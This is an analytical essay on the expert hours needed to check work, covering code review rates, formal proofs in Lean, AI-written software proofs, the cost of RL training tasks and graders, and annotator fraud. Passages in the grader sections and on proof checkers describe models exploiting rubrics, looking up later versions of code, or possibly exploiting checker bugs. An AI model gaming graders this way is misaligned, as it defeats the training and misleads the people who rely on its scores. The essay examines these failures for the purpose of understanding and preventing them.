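IBM developed formal code inspection in the 1970s. Each member of a team first studies the code alone, and then the team meets to go through it line by line. For operating-system code, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) suggests planning for 125 lines an hour of preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting, with four people. At those rates, a thousand lines take 4 × (1,000/125 + 1,000/150), or about 59 person-hours, not including time to fix errors. That is about 17 lines per person-hour. Fagan limits meetings to two hours, twice a day, because teams find fewer errors after that.

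He calls these rates conservative, and simpler programs can be inspected faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspected a business program of 4,439 statements at 539 an hour, after preparing at 709 an hour. For a team of four, that is about 77 statements per person-hour, including preparation. Design and code inspections found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of six months of use. The true share could be lower, because some errors may have stayed hidden for longer.

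Most companies now use a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read each change on screen. The best-known study covers 50 developers at Cisco, who reviewed 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews over ten months. SmartBear, which sells the review software they used, summarized the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear concluded that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that reviewers get the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less and become much less effective after about an hour.

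SmartBear's rules of thumb give a rough idea of what haste costs. They put new code at 50 or more defects per thousand lines and a reviewer's yield at about 15 defects an hour. If that yield stays the same at any speed, a reviewer who reads v lines an hour finds this share of the defects:

share found = 15 / (0.05 × v) = 300/v

The share is 100% at 300 lines an hour, 50% at 600 and 30% at 1,000. Real reviewers do worse than this at low speeds. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and controlled for other influences on quality. Programmers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines an hour or less found only a little over half of its defects.

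Few teams seem to keep to the recommended limits. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times SmartBear's recommended maximum of 400, though a few very large changes may have raised the average.

### Text

Freelance proofreaders usually plan on 2,000 to 3,000 words an hour, but they check only spelling, punctuation and layout. Revising a translation is closer to expert oversight, because the reviser compares every sentence with the original. Revisers usually plan on about 1,000 words an hour. A translator produces perhaps 2,500 words in an eight-hour day, so revision takes about 31% as long as translation, close to the 27% in GDPval. Twice as many words take about twice as long to revise, so the checking exponent (β) is about 1.

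Peer reviewers have to judge whether a paper's argument is right as well as how it reads. In a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that tracked peer review, reviewers spent a median of five hours on each review. For a 7,000-word paper, that is 1,400 words an hour, which is faster than a reviser checks a translation.

Reviewers miss many errors at this speed. In a study published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ papers with nine major errors planted in each. Reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average in the first paper, and training improved this only slightly. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would catch 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the errors in 15 hours of work. In practice they would catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

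| Work | Typical rate | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection of operating-system code | 17 lines per person-hour | Any error in the logic |
| Team inspection of business code | 77 statements per person-hour | Any error in the logic |
| Review of a code change by one person | 300 lines an hour | Defects that stand out on a careful reading |
| Proofreading | 2,000 to 3,000 words an hour | Slips in the text |
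| Translation revision | 1,000 words an hour | Differences from the original |
| Peer review | 5 hours per paper | Flaws in the method or argument |

### The queue for AI-written code

AI lets programmers write code much faster than their colleagues can read it. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared teams with high and low AI use in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), using data on more than 10,000 developers. The teams with high AI use merged 98% more changes into their codebases, and the average change was 154% larger. If both averages describe the same teams, reviewers had about five times as many lines to read.

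Reviews took 91% longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9%. These are correlations from a company with a product to sell, and the teams that adopted AI early may have differed in other ways. But if the volume of code grew fivefold while review time less than doubled, reviewers were probably reading faster or skipping more of it.

Review queues also lengthen faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and changes arriving at random, the average wait before a review starts is:

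wait = h × ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here h is the time it takes to check one change, and ρ is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. When ρ is 60%, a change waits 1.5 times as long as its review takes. If the reviewer gets 50% more changes, ρ rises to 90% and the wait rises to nine times the review time. If the number of changes doubles, reviews would need 120% of the reviewer's available time, so the queue grows until the team adds reviewers or the reviewer starts to skim.

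Automatic tests don't remove the need for this reading. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes without relying on the test results. About half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for maintainers' inconsistency. The fixes came from 2024 and 2025 models, and current models would probably do better.

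Maintainers reject working code partly because they will have to maintain it. Researchers classified 759 defects that reviewers had found in an earlier period, and 75% had no effect on the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change. A test suite can't detect most such problems, so training a model only to pass tests does little to teach it to avoid them.

### From referees to proof checkers

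Mathematicians have faced the same problem with long proofs. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. His student Samuel Ferguson proved a crucial part of it. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

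The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway. By then Hales had started a project to write a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. He expected it to take about 20 work-years. His team finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

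Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, turned to a computer because of what he called "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it using the proof assistant Lean, with only minor corrections, according to a presentation from the Lean project (2026). The team did this without fully understanding the proof, since Lean checked each step as they went.

Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how AI changed this. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months to verify in the 1990s, and in 2024 mathematicians began formalizing it, expecting the work to take several years. In 2026 Claude wrote a complete formal proof, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

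The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because there was no human proof to compare the formal one with. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

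At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 57,000 hours to read it, or 28 work-years of 2,000 hours. At the $138 an hour used earlier, that would cost $7.8 million. A team working at the pace of an IBM inspection would need about a million person-hours. These estimates are low, because the rates come from ordinary software, and a line of a proof can depend on a definition thousands of files away.

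The Lean community certified the proof in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly the one in Mathlib.
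4. Several independent proof checkers accepted every step.

Only the first check required anybody to think about mathematics. Even if 50 people had each spent an eight-hour day on the other checks, the total would have been 400 hours, less than 1% of the time needed to read the proof.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. One person could read that in about 250 hours, for roughly $35,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six proof checkers accepted it after a five-hour run. The shorter version is therefore more useful to mathematicians who want to understand the argument than to anyone who doubts it.

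Understanding the proof still takes expert time. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with help from AI, and the second draft is already 265 pages long. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on Lean for those. Mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere have to do this work, but a lab that only needs to know whether an answer is right can skip it.

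### What people still have to read

Proof checkers can have bugs, and AI systems found several in Lean's own checker in August 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to. Still, shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, he finished building a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Experts had to supervise its construction closely, but everyone who checks a Lean proof can now reuse it.

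Checking that the formal statement expresses the intended claim is harder to automate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone who knows Lean can spot the error in a two-line statement like this, but some statements depend on far more code.

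| Statement | Lines to check | Hours at 300 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 | Under a minute |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 19 |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | 33 or more |

The second row counts only the lines that contain the relevant definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, but Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

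OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one day, October 6, 2026. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), which comes to about 2,200 hours. Having one referee check each paper would take about 3,600 hours at the five-hour median for peer review, and mathematics papers often take much longer.

OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of the results, but in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary. A reader who saw only that the code compiled would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. Three papers without Lean code have already been retracted over a sign error.

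Writing a clear formal statement can take longer than reading one. Engineers at the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalize a paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions and theorem statements, which worked but were hard to read.

### Proofs about software

Until recently, proving software correct took far more labor than reading it. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, which one person could read in 29 hours. Proving that it does exactly what its specification requires took about 20 work-years, or 40,000 hours. That much work was rarely worth doing except for software in aircraft or weapons, where a missed error could kill someone.

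Anthropic and the verification company Theorem have shown how much AI reduces the work of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At 300 lines an hour, a person would need 600,000 hours to read them, but the proof assistant Rocq checks them instead.

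The project needed few expert hours for specifications because programmers had already written most of the necessary material in the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Anthropic develops a technique for the formal verification of existing software using AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error, and in the process found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

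Each compiled test program needed about 600,000 lines of proof, which implies that there were around 300 programs. If each has 200 lines of source code, a person could read the source of all of them in about 200 hours.

Working on compiled code also avoids a common weakness of AI-written proofs. A model may make mistakes when it translates a program into a formal language, and the proof is then about a different program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which models' formal descriptions of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the figures come from academic research. The Anthropic proofs cover the machine instructions themselves, though only for RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026)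 describes a first proof of this kind for a complete program on x86, a much more widely used family of chips.

"No memory errors" is an unusually convenient property to prove, because it means the same thing for every library and nobody disputes that it is desirable. But a payroll library with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong tax. To rule that out, somebody has to write down what the right tax is in every case, and somebody else has to check that specification. Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard, but few programs have such a standard.

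Experts also have to check the limits of a proof, because a customer who reads only the word "verified" may trust code that no proof covers. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026), by the consultancy Symbolic Software, described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company explains to customers what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions. Cryspen also began to revise its documentation to make this clearer.

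### Law, medicine and strategy

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions, but lawyers and doctors spend much of their time deciding which assumptions fit the case. A contract may require "reasonable efforts", and two good lawyers can disagree about whether a supplier's efforts were reasonable. A program can confirm that a cited judgment exists and is quoted accurately, but it can't prove that a judge will find the argument persuasive.

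In medicine, software can check a prescription against a dose limit or a list of known interactions. Whether a frail patient should have the drug at all depends on an examination, incomplete records and what the patient wants. The outcome doesn't prove the decision right or wrong, since a patient can recover after a bad decision or die after a good one. A business strategy is even harder to check, because the results may take years to appear and nobody sees what the alternative would have produced.

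Experts in these fields therefore still have to read the work. If a model drafts 300 pages of merger documents at 400 words a page, a lawyer who checks them at a reviser's pace of 1,000 words an hour needs 120 hours, or three working weeks. Software could check the cross-references and arithmetic, but the lawyer would still have to read every clause to notice that one is missing.

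## Expert labor in building training environments and graders

A lawyer can write down once what a correct answer to a legal task must contain, and a grading model can then apply that rubric to every attempt made by the model being trained. The lawyer couldn't read every attempt, because there may be hundreds. In fields without a proof checker, such rubrics are the main way labs reduce the expert time they need. They can save a great deal of time, but only if the task stays useful for long enough and the model being trained can't cheat the grader.

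### One legal task, step by step

In his talk at Sequoia Capital, Foody describes a task from APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking. The task is to compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under an Oil and Petroleum Act. A model has to find the answer in the files of a legal project, so someone has to invent the project first.

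Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on their own cases and outline a data room, the messages, emails and documents that go with it. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of professionals acted out each project over 5 to 10 days, taking roles such as partner and associate, with one of them playing the customer. Mercor calls the result a world. The test has 33 worlds, averaging 166 files each.

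Software engineers then load the files into copies of office programs, in this case Google Workspace. A lawyer writes the prompt, a reference answer and a rubric. The rubrics for law tasks have four or five criteria on average, and an answer either meets or fails each one. While drafting, the writers try the task on current models and revise it until it is hard enough.

| Step | What the expert does | What models and software do |
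|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Writes it from a real project | Little |
| Files | Outlines the data room | Draft much of the content |
| Cloned apps | Nothing, since software engineers build them | Help the engineers write code |
| Prompt | Writes the request | Attempt drafts, which shows how hard they are |
| Rubric and reference answer | Writes both | Help the expert see where attempts go wrong |
| Trial rollouts | Nothing | Make the attempts and score them |
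| Comparison with human judgment | Grades a sample without seeing the scores | Flag doubtful scores |
| Repair | Decides what the grader should accept | Repeat the rollouts |

Experts still write the rubric because, according to Foody, a model gets only about half the criteria right when describing its own mistakes.

To test the grading model, experts independently scored a sample of 747 criteria, and the model agreed with them on 98.5%. It wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that answers had met. Because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, the model would fail about 8% of fully correct answers to law tasks if these errors are independent.

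Other experts did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, which took 1.37 hours per task, or about 130 hours. They found minor faults in 10% of these tasks, and the team then made similar corrections throughout the set. Solving only a fifth of the tasks was a quick way to find common faults, but it would miss errors specific to the tasks they didn't solve.

Repair is the hardest step to budget for. Suppose the rubric for the liability task rewards any answer that mentions the correct limit. A model could learn to list six possible limits, including the correct one. The lawyer would have to add a criterion that requires a single figure, without penalizing an answer that sensibly mentions a second figure as an exception. The team would then run the model again and look for other ways it exploits the rubric.

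Barber and Denain's interviewees say resistance to such reward hacking is the most important quality of a task, and one founder says achieving it takes many iterations. In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. At Mechanize, which builds software engineering tasks, a typical task takes about a week from idea to submission. Its engineers find it fairly easy to come up with the idea and write the first grader, and spend most of their effort making the grader robust, fair and consistent.

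### What tasks and environments cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said each task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Foody gives a wider range for Mercor, from $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as his example for law.

He also explains the labor cost behind such a price. If a task takes ten hours and the expert earns $150 an hour, the labor costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. If experts receive 65% of the bill, as in the earlier examples, the customer pays about $2,300. At the same hourly rate and share, a $200 task pays for only 52 minutes of expert time, a $2,000 task for almost nine hours and a $20,000 task for 87 hours.

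An expert can't do all the steps in the table in 52 minutes. Cheap tasks must rely on lower-paid workers, on automation or on several buyers sharing the cost. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so exclusivity alone could explain much of the tenfold range in typical prices.

Automation goes furthest in coding, where programmers have already written both the problem and the grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a pipeline that starts with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and keeps those whose tests fail before the change and pass after it, leaving 21,336 tasks. A language model works out how to install each program. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. No expert had to write these tasks one by one, but the graders are only as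 good as the original programmers' tests.

The simulated workplace costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimates that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) repeats hearsay about Anthropic or OpenAI paying over $10 million for a single environment.

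These sums are smaller per task, because one cloned app can support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 product adds $1,500. Most of that pays for programming. But the people who fill a world with realistic files have to know the profession. If a team of four had worked full time on an APEX-Agents world for 5 to 10 days, that would have taken 160 to 320 hours. Spread over an average of 14.5 tasks, that is 11 to 22 hours per task, possibly more than the tasks took to write. Using models to draft the files therefore saves a lot of expert time, and so does writing more tasks for each world. But a model would learn less from a hundred tasks about the same oil tankers than from a hundred about different cases.

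Chinese prices look lower, but they are for examples of work, and the buyer still needs a grader. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, reports that labs pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430) for a record of a user's actions in an app and about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a record of a complete piece of work. Researchers at Chinese labs told Interconnects that the data on sale was often poor and that they spent a good deal of their own time building environments. Vendor prices don't include those hours, or the hours of the in-house teams that American labs are building.

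### Expert minutes per rollout

A grader saves labor because the expert works once per task, however many outputs the model produces. Suppose a task takes ten hours to build, and a lab uses it in five training runs with 64 rollouts each. The expert time per rollout is:

(10 × 60 minutes) / (64 × 5) = 1.9 minutes

At $150 an hour, this costs $4.69 per rollout. If an expert instead spent an hour on each of the 320 rollouts, grading would take 320 hours and cost $48,000.

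The calculation assumes that the model learns something from every rollout, which it often doesn't. One reason is that many training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If all the attempts get the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. For a task with pass rate p, the chance that n independent rollouts all get the same score is:

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that every rollout fails is 72% for 16 rollouts, 27% for 64 and 8% for 128. That explains why Barber and Denain's interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Foody looks for tasks that a model usually fails but solves once or twice in 16 attempts. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible rather than hard. A second expert can show that the task is possible by solving it without seeing the answer, but this adds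 to the labor.

A lab may also have to discard a task as too easy before using it five times. The environment keeps more of its value than the task does, because labs reuse website copies for later models and so can order harder tasks for the same site. They can also still use successful attempts at the old tasks as examples for other kinds of training.

When a model can exploit a grader, the lab loses more than the hours spent repairing it. If the lab finds the flaw only after a training run, it has already paid for rollouts that rewarded the wrong behavior, and if it never finds the flaw, it trains the model to cheat. Even well-known tests contain serious faults. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, found material faults in 59.4% of them, and stopped using the test.

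The next table shows how these problems change the 1.9 minutes. It assumes three repairs of five hours each and adds the hours spent on useless tasks to those spent on useful ones.

| Case | Expert hours per useful task | Useful rollouts | Expert minutes per useful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 10 | 320 | 1.9 |
| Half the tasks give every rollout the same score | 20 | 320 | 3.8 |
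| The grader needs three repairs | 25 | 320 | 4.7 |
| The model outgrows the task after one run | 10 | 64 | 9.4 |
| All three problems | 50 | 64 | 47 |

In the worst case, the lab spends almost as much expert time per useful rollout as GDPval's graders spent comparing two pieces of work. The rubric would save very little expert time, although a lab with this many problems would probably stop and fix its process. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain says the difficulty is managing experts and controlling the quality of their work, and that finding them is not very hard.

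### Should a lab pay thousands of dollars for a task?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that it should. All three work at Mechanize. They estimate what a lab spends on computing for each task:

compute per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per run × runs

At 500,000 tokens per rollout, $15 per million tokens, 64 rollouts per run and five runs, the compute for one task costs $2,400. They argue that tasks and compute are complements, so a lab that spends too little on one wastes much of what it spends on the other. Buying a $100 task to save money makes little sense if the model then learns very little from $2,400 of compute. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

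Each input is open to question:

- Rollouts averaged only about 100,000 tokens at the time, which gives $480 per task. The larger number assumes that length would grow fivefold in a year.
- The price is what customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the cost of training because the developer could have sold the same computing power to customers.
- They attribute the 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own paper describes a run with 16 answers per question. With 16, the total falls to $600.
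- They call five runs conservative, but a task that models soon outgrow may not last that long.

The argument also leaves out how much a task improves when a lab pays more for it. Spending another $1,000 makes sense only if it raises the value of the $2,400 of compute by at least $1,000, or 42%. An extra day of work could easily do that if it closes a loophole in the grader, but probably not if it goes into polishing the emails in the data room.

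Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, agrees that labs have reason to spend heavily on environments. But in the comments he writes that Mechanize's prediction is too high for the average environment, by "maybe 10x or more". He expects labs to train on many smaller tasks with shorter rollouts, and he notes that customers can easily pay three times what the computing costs the developer. He also expects labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can buy more chips much faster than they can organize more skilled labor.

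Greenblatt estimates that compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 per run, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Another commenter replied that 500,000 tokens isn't especially long for such tasks, which often use millions. Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks, and he finds it more plausible that labs will pay Mechanize's prices for some tasks than for the typical one.

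Prices reported since then mostly support Greenblatt's estimate for the average task. His tenth of "a few thousand dollars" is a few hundred, which is within the interviewees' range of $200 to $2,000, and the thousands of coding tasks that labs extract automatically lower the average further. His expectation about total spending also fits what is known of Anthropic, which planned to spend $1 billion on environments, about 5% of its compute bill for the first nine months of 2026. Mechanize's estimate was closer for specialist work, since Mercor's $2,000 for a law task is almost as much as Mechanize predicted.

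In his talk, Foody describes a real training run that can be compared with the $2,400 figure. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks with about $500,000 of compute, and its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is $278 of compute per task, or about $1,400 if a lab used the tasks in five such runs. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. A frontier lab would spend more on compute per task because its models cost more to run. But for a smaller company that uses the tasks only once, the experts' work costs much more than the compute.

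Mechanize has a commercial interest in the argument, because its own tasks are expensive to make. Its job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers a junior engineer $300,000 a year, or $6,000 per task at one task a week for 50 weeks. Another, *Software Engineering Intern*, offers $100 an hour, or $4,000 for a 40-hour week. Unless Mechanize sells each task to several labs, it has to charge well above the typical price.

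### Why graders matter more on long tasks

A longer task makes each score more expensive, and the score may contain no more information than before. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score therefore gives a model at most one bit per rollout, and less if the result was easy to predict. For a pass rate of p, the average information per rollout is:

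−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

At Mechanize's assumed length and price, a rollout costs $7.50, which gives the following cost per bit.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Compute cost per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | $7.50 |
| 70% | 0.88 | $8.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | $16 |
| 2% | 0.14 | $53 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | Nothing learned |

Ord estimates that a model can gain about three bits per token for most of its training on general text. A task at the edge of the model's ability may take a million tokens to yield less than one bit, which is roughly a million times less information per token. He cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether it did a task correctly is more valuable than a bit about the wording of a blog comment.

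Because each score carries so little information, grading errors are very damaging. If a model succeeds half the time and the grader gets one score in ten wrong at random, each score carries only 0.53 bits about whether the model really succeeded, compared with 1 bit from an error-free grader. On hard tasks, passing bad answers is a greater danger than failing good ones. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of rollouts, and the grader passes every success but also 2% of the failures. Then about half the rollouts that get rewarded are failures. Random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but the effect of an exploit in the grader doesn't, because the model learns to repeat the exploit.

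Partial credit can increase the information per rollout. A rubric with four independent criteria can give up to four bits instead of one, if the lab trains on the separate scores. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training than a pass or fail. If an expert can write another criterion in a few minutes, adding one may be the cheapest way for a lab to get more information, since it applies to every rollout. But Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits this way, and each new criterion gives the model something else to exploit.

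Longer tasks also spread the expert's hours over fewer rollouts. Mechanize's $2,400 pays for 320 rollouts of 500,000 tokens but only 32 rollouts of 5 million. With 32 rollouts, ten hours of expert work comes to 19 minutes per rollout. If the longer task also takes ten times as long to write, the expert time rises to just over three hours per rollout, in the range an expert might need to grade a week-long piece of work by hand. A lab can avoid this by spending more on compute for each task, as Mechanize expects, or by finding ways to write long tasks in less expert time.

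## Annotators who secretly use AI or fake their credentials

A lab can use one lawyer's rubric to score hundreds of rollouts, so it has a lot to lose if the person who wrote the rubric copied it from a chatbot or isn't a lawyer. If only 70% of paid hours are usable (q = 70%), a lab that pays $138 an hour spends $138/0.7, or about $197, per usable hour, not including the cost of finding out which hours were bad.

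Honest mistakes lower q, but so do secret chatbot use, false credentials, shared accounts and padded time. If the dishonest practices occur independently of each other, the share that survives them is:

q = (1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − t)

Here u is the share of hours in which a chatbot did the work, v is the share worked by someone unqualified, and t is the share billed but not worked. With invented values of 15%, 10% and 8%, q is about 70%. The same people may do several of these things, since someone who rents an account may also be more willing to use a chatbot. With these values, q would be 85% if the three groups of hours overlapped completely and 67% if they didn't overlap at all.

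### Secret use of chatbots

The best-known measurement is from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human ones from a study that predated ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on unseen summaries. They then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers, and it flagged 33% or 46% of them as AI-written, depending on the threshold used. With so few summaries, the 95% intervals for the two estimates stretch from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs gave some support, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

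Summarizing is also a task well suited to chatbots. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more ordinary task, a short survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people in the US took in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. This flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on MTurk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a good record on the platform did not protect against this.

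These flags mark suspected AI use, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm what anyone did. They also include people who only used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

Vendors of expert work don't appear to have published their own figures on how often annotators secretly use AI, so the available evidence is testimony. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand workers. One said that people are let go for using AI "all the time" and that "tons" have been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

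Poor working conditions can encourage annotators to use AI. Tech Policy Press describes workers in Brazil, hired through the vendor Appen for a Meta project, who used ChatGPT to classify information because they were under pressure and lacked adequate guidelines. Appen and Meta declined to answer questions about training and pay.

The table shows what a $138 hour would cost if experts used chatbots as often as these crowd workers and nothing else went wrong.

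| Crowd measurement | Share flagged | Usable share | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 2025 | 8% | 92% | $150 |
| MTurk, 2023, stricter threshold | 33% | 67% | $206 |
| MTurk, 2023, looser threshold | 46% | 54% | $256 |
| MTurk, 2025 | 84% | 16% | About $850 |

Experts have more to lose than someone earning $1 per summary, and vendors screen them more closely. But their tasks are harder, so a chatbot also saves them more effort. The temptation probably depends on the task too. A question writer who is paid to defeat current models gains little by asking one for ideas, while a grader can paste in two reports and get a plausible verdict in seconds. A reasonable guess is that 70% of paid expert hours are usable, though anything from 50% to 90% would be unsurprising. Across that range, a usable hour would cost between $153 and $276.

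### False credentials and rented accounts

The most detailed case of missing credentials is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program, which was meant to supply Google with specialists. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning, and many were paid for it. A former manager of the work queue said clients required certain degrees, but nobody checked that contributors had them. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before it reached customers.

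An account can also belong to a real, verified person while somebody else does the work. Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, pays according to local wages, so an account in a rich country is worth renting. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $30 and another $50, and never handed it over. Another reporter posed as an account owner and offered workers 40% of the earnings, which would be $14 an hour on a $35 account. Several Kenyans replied, and one said a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%.

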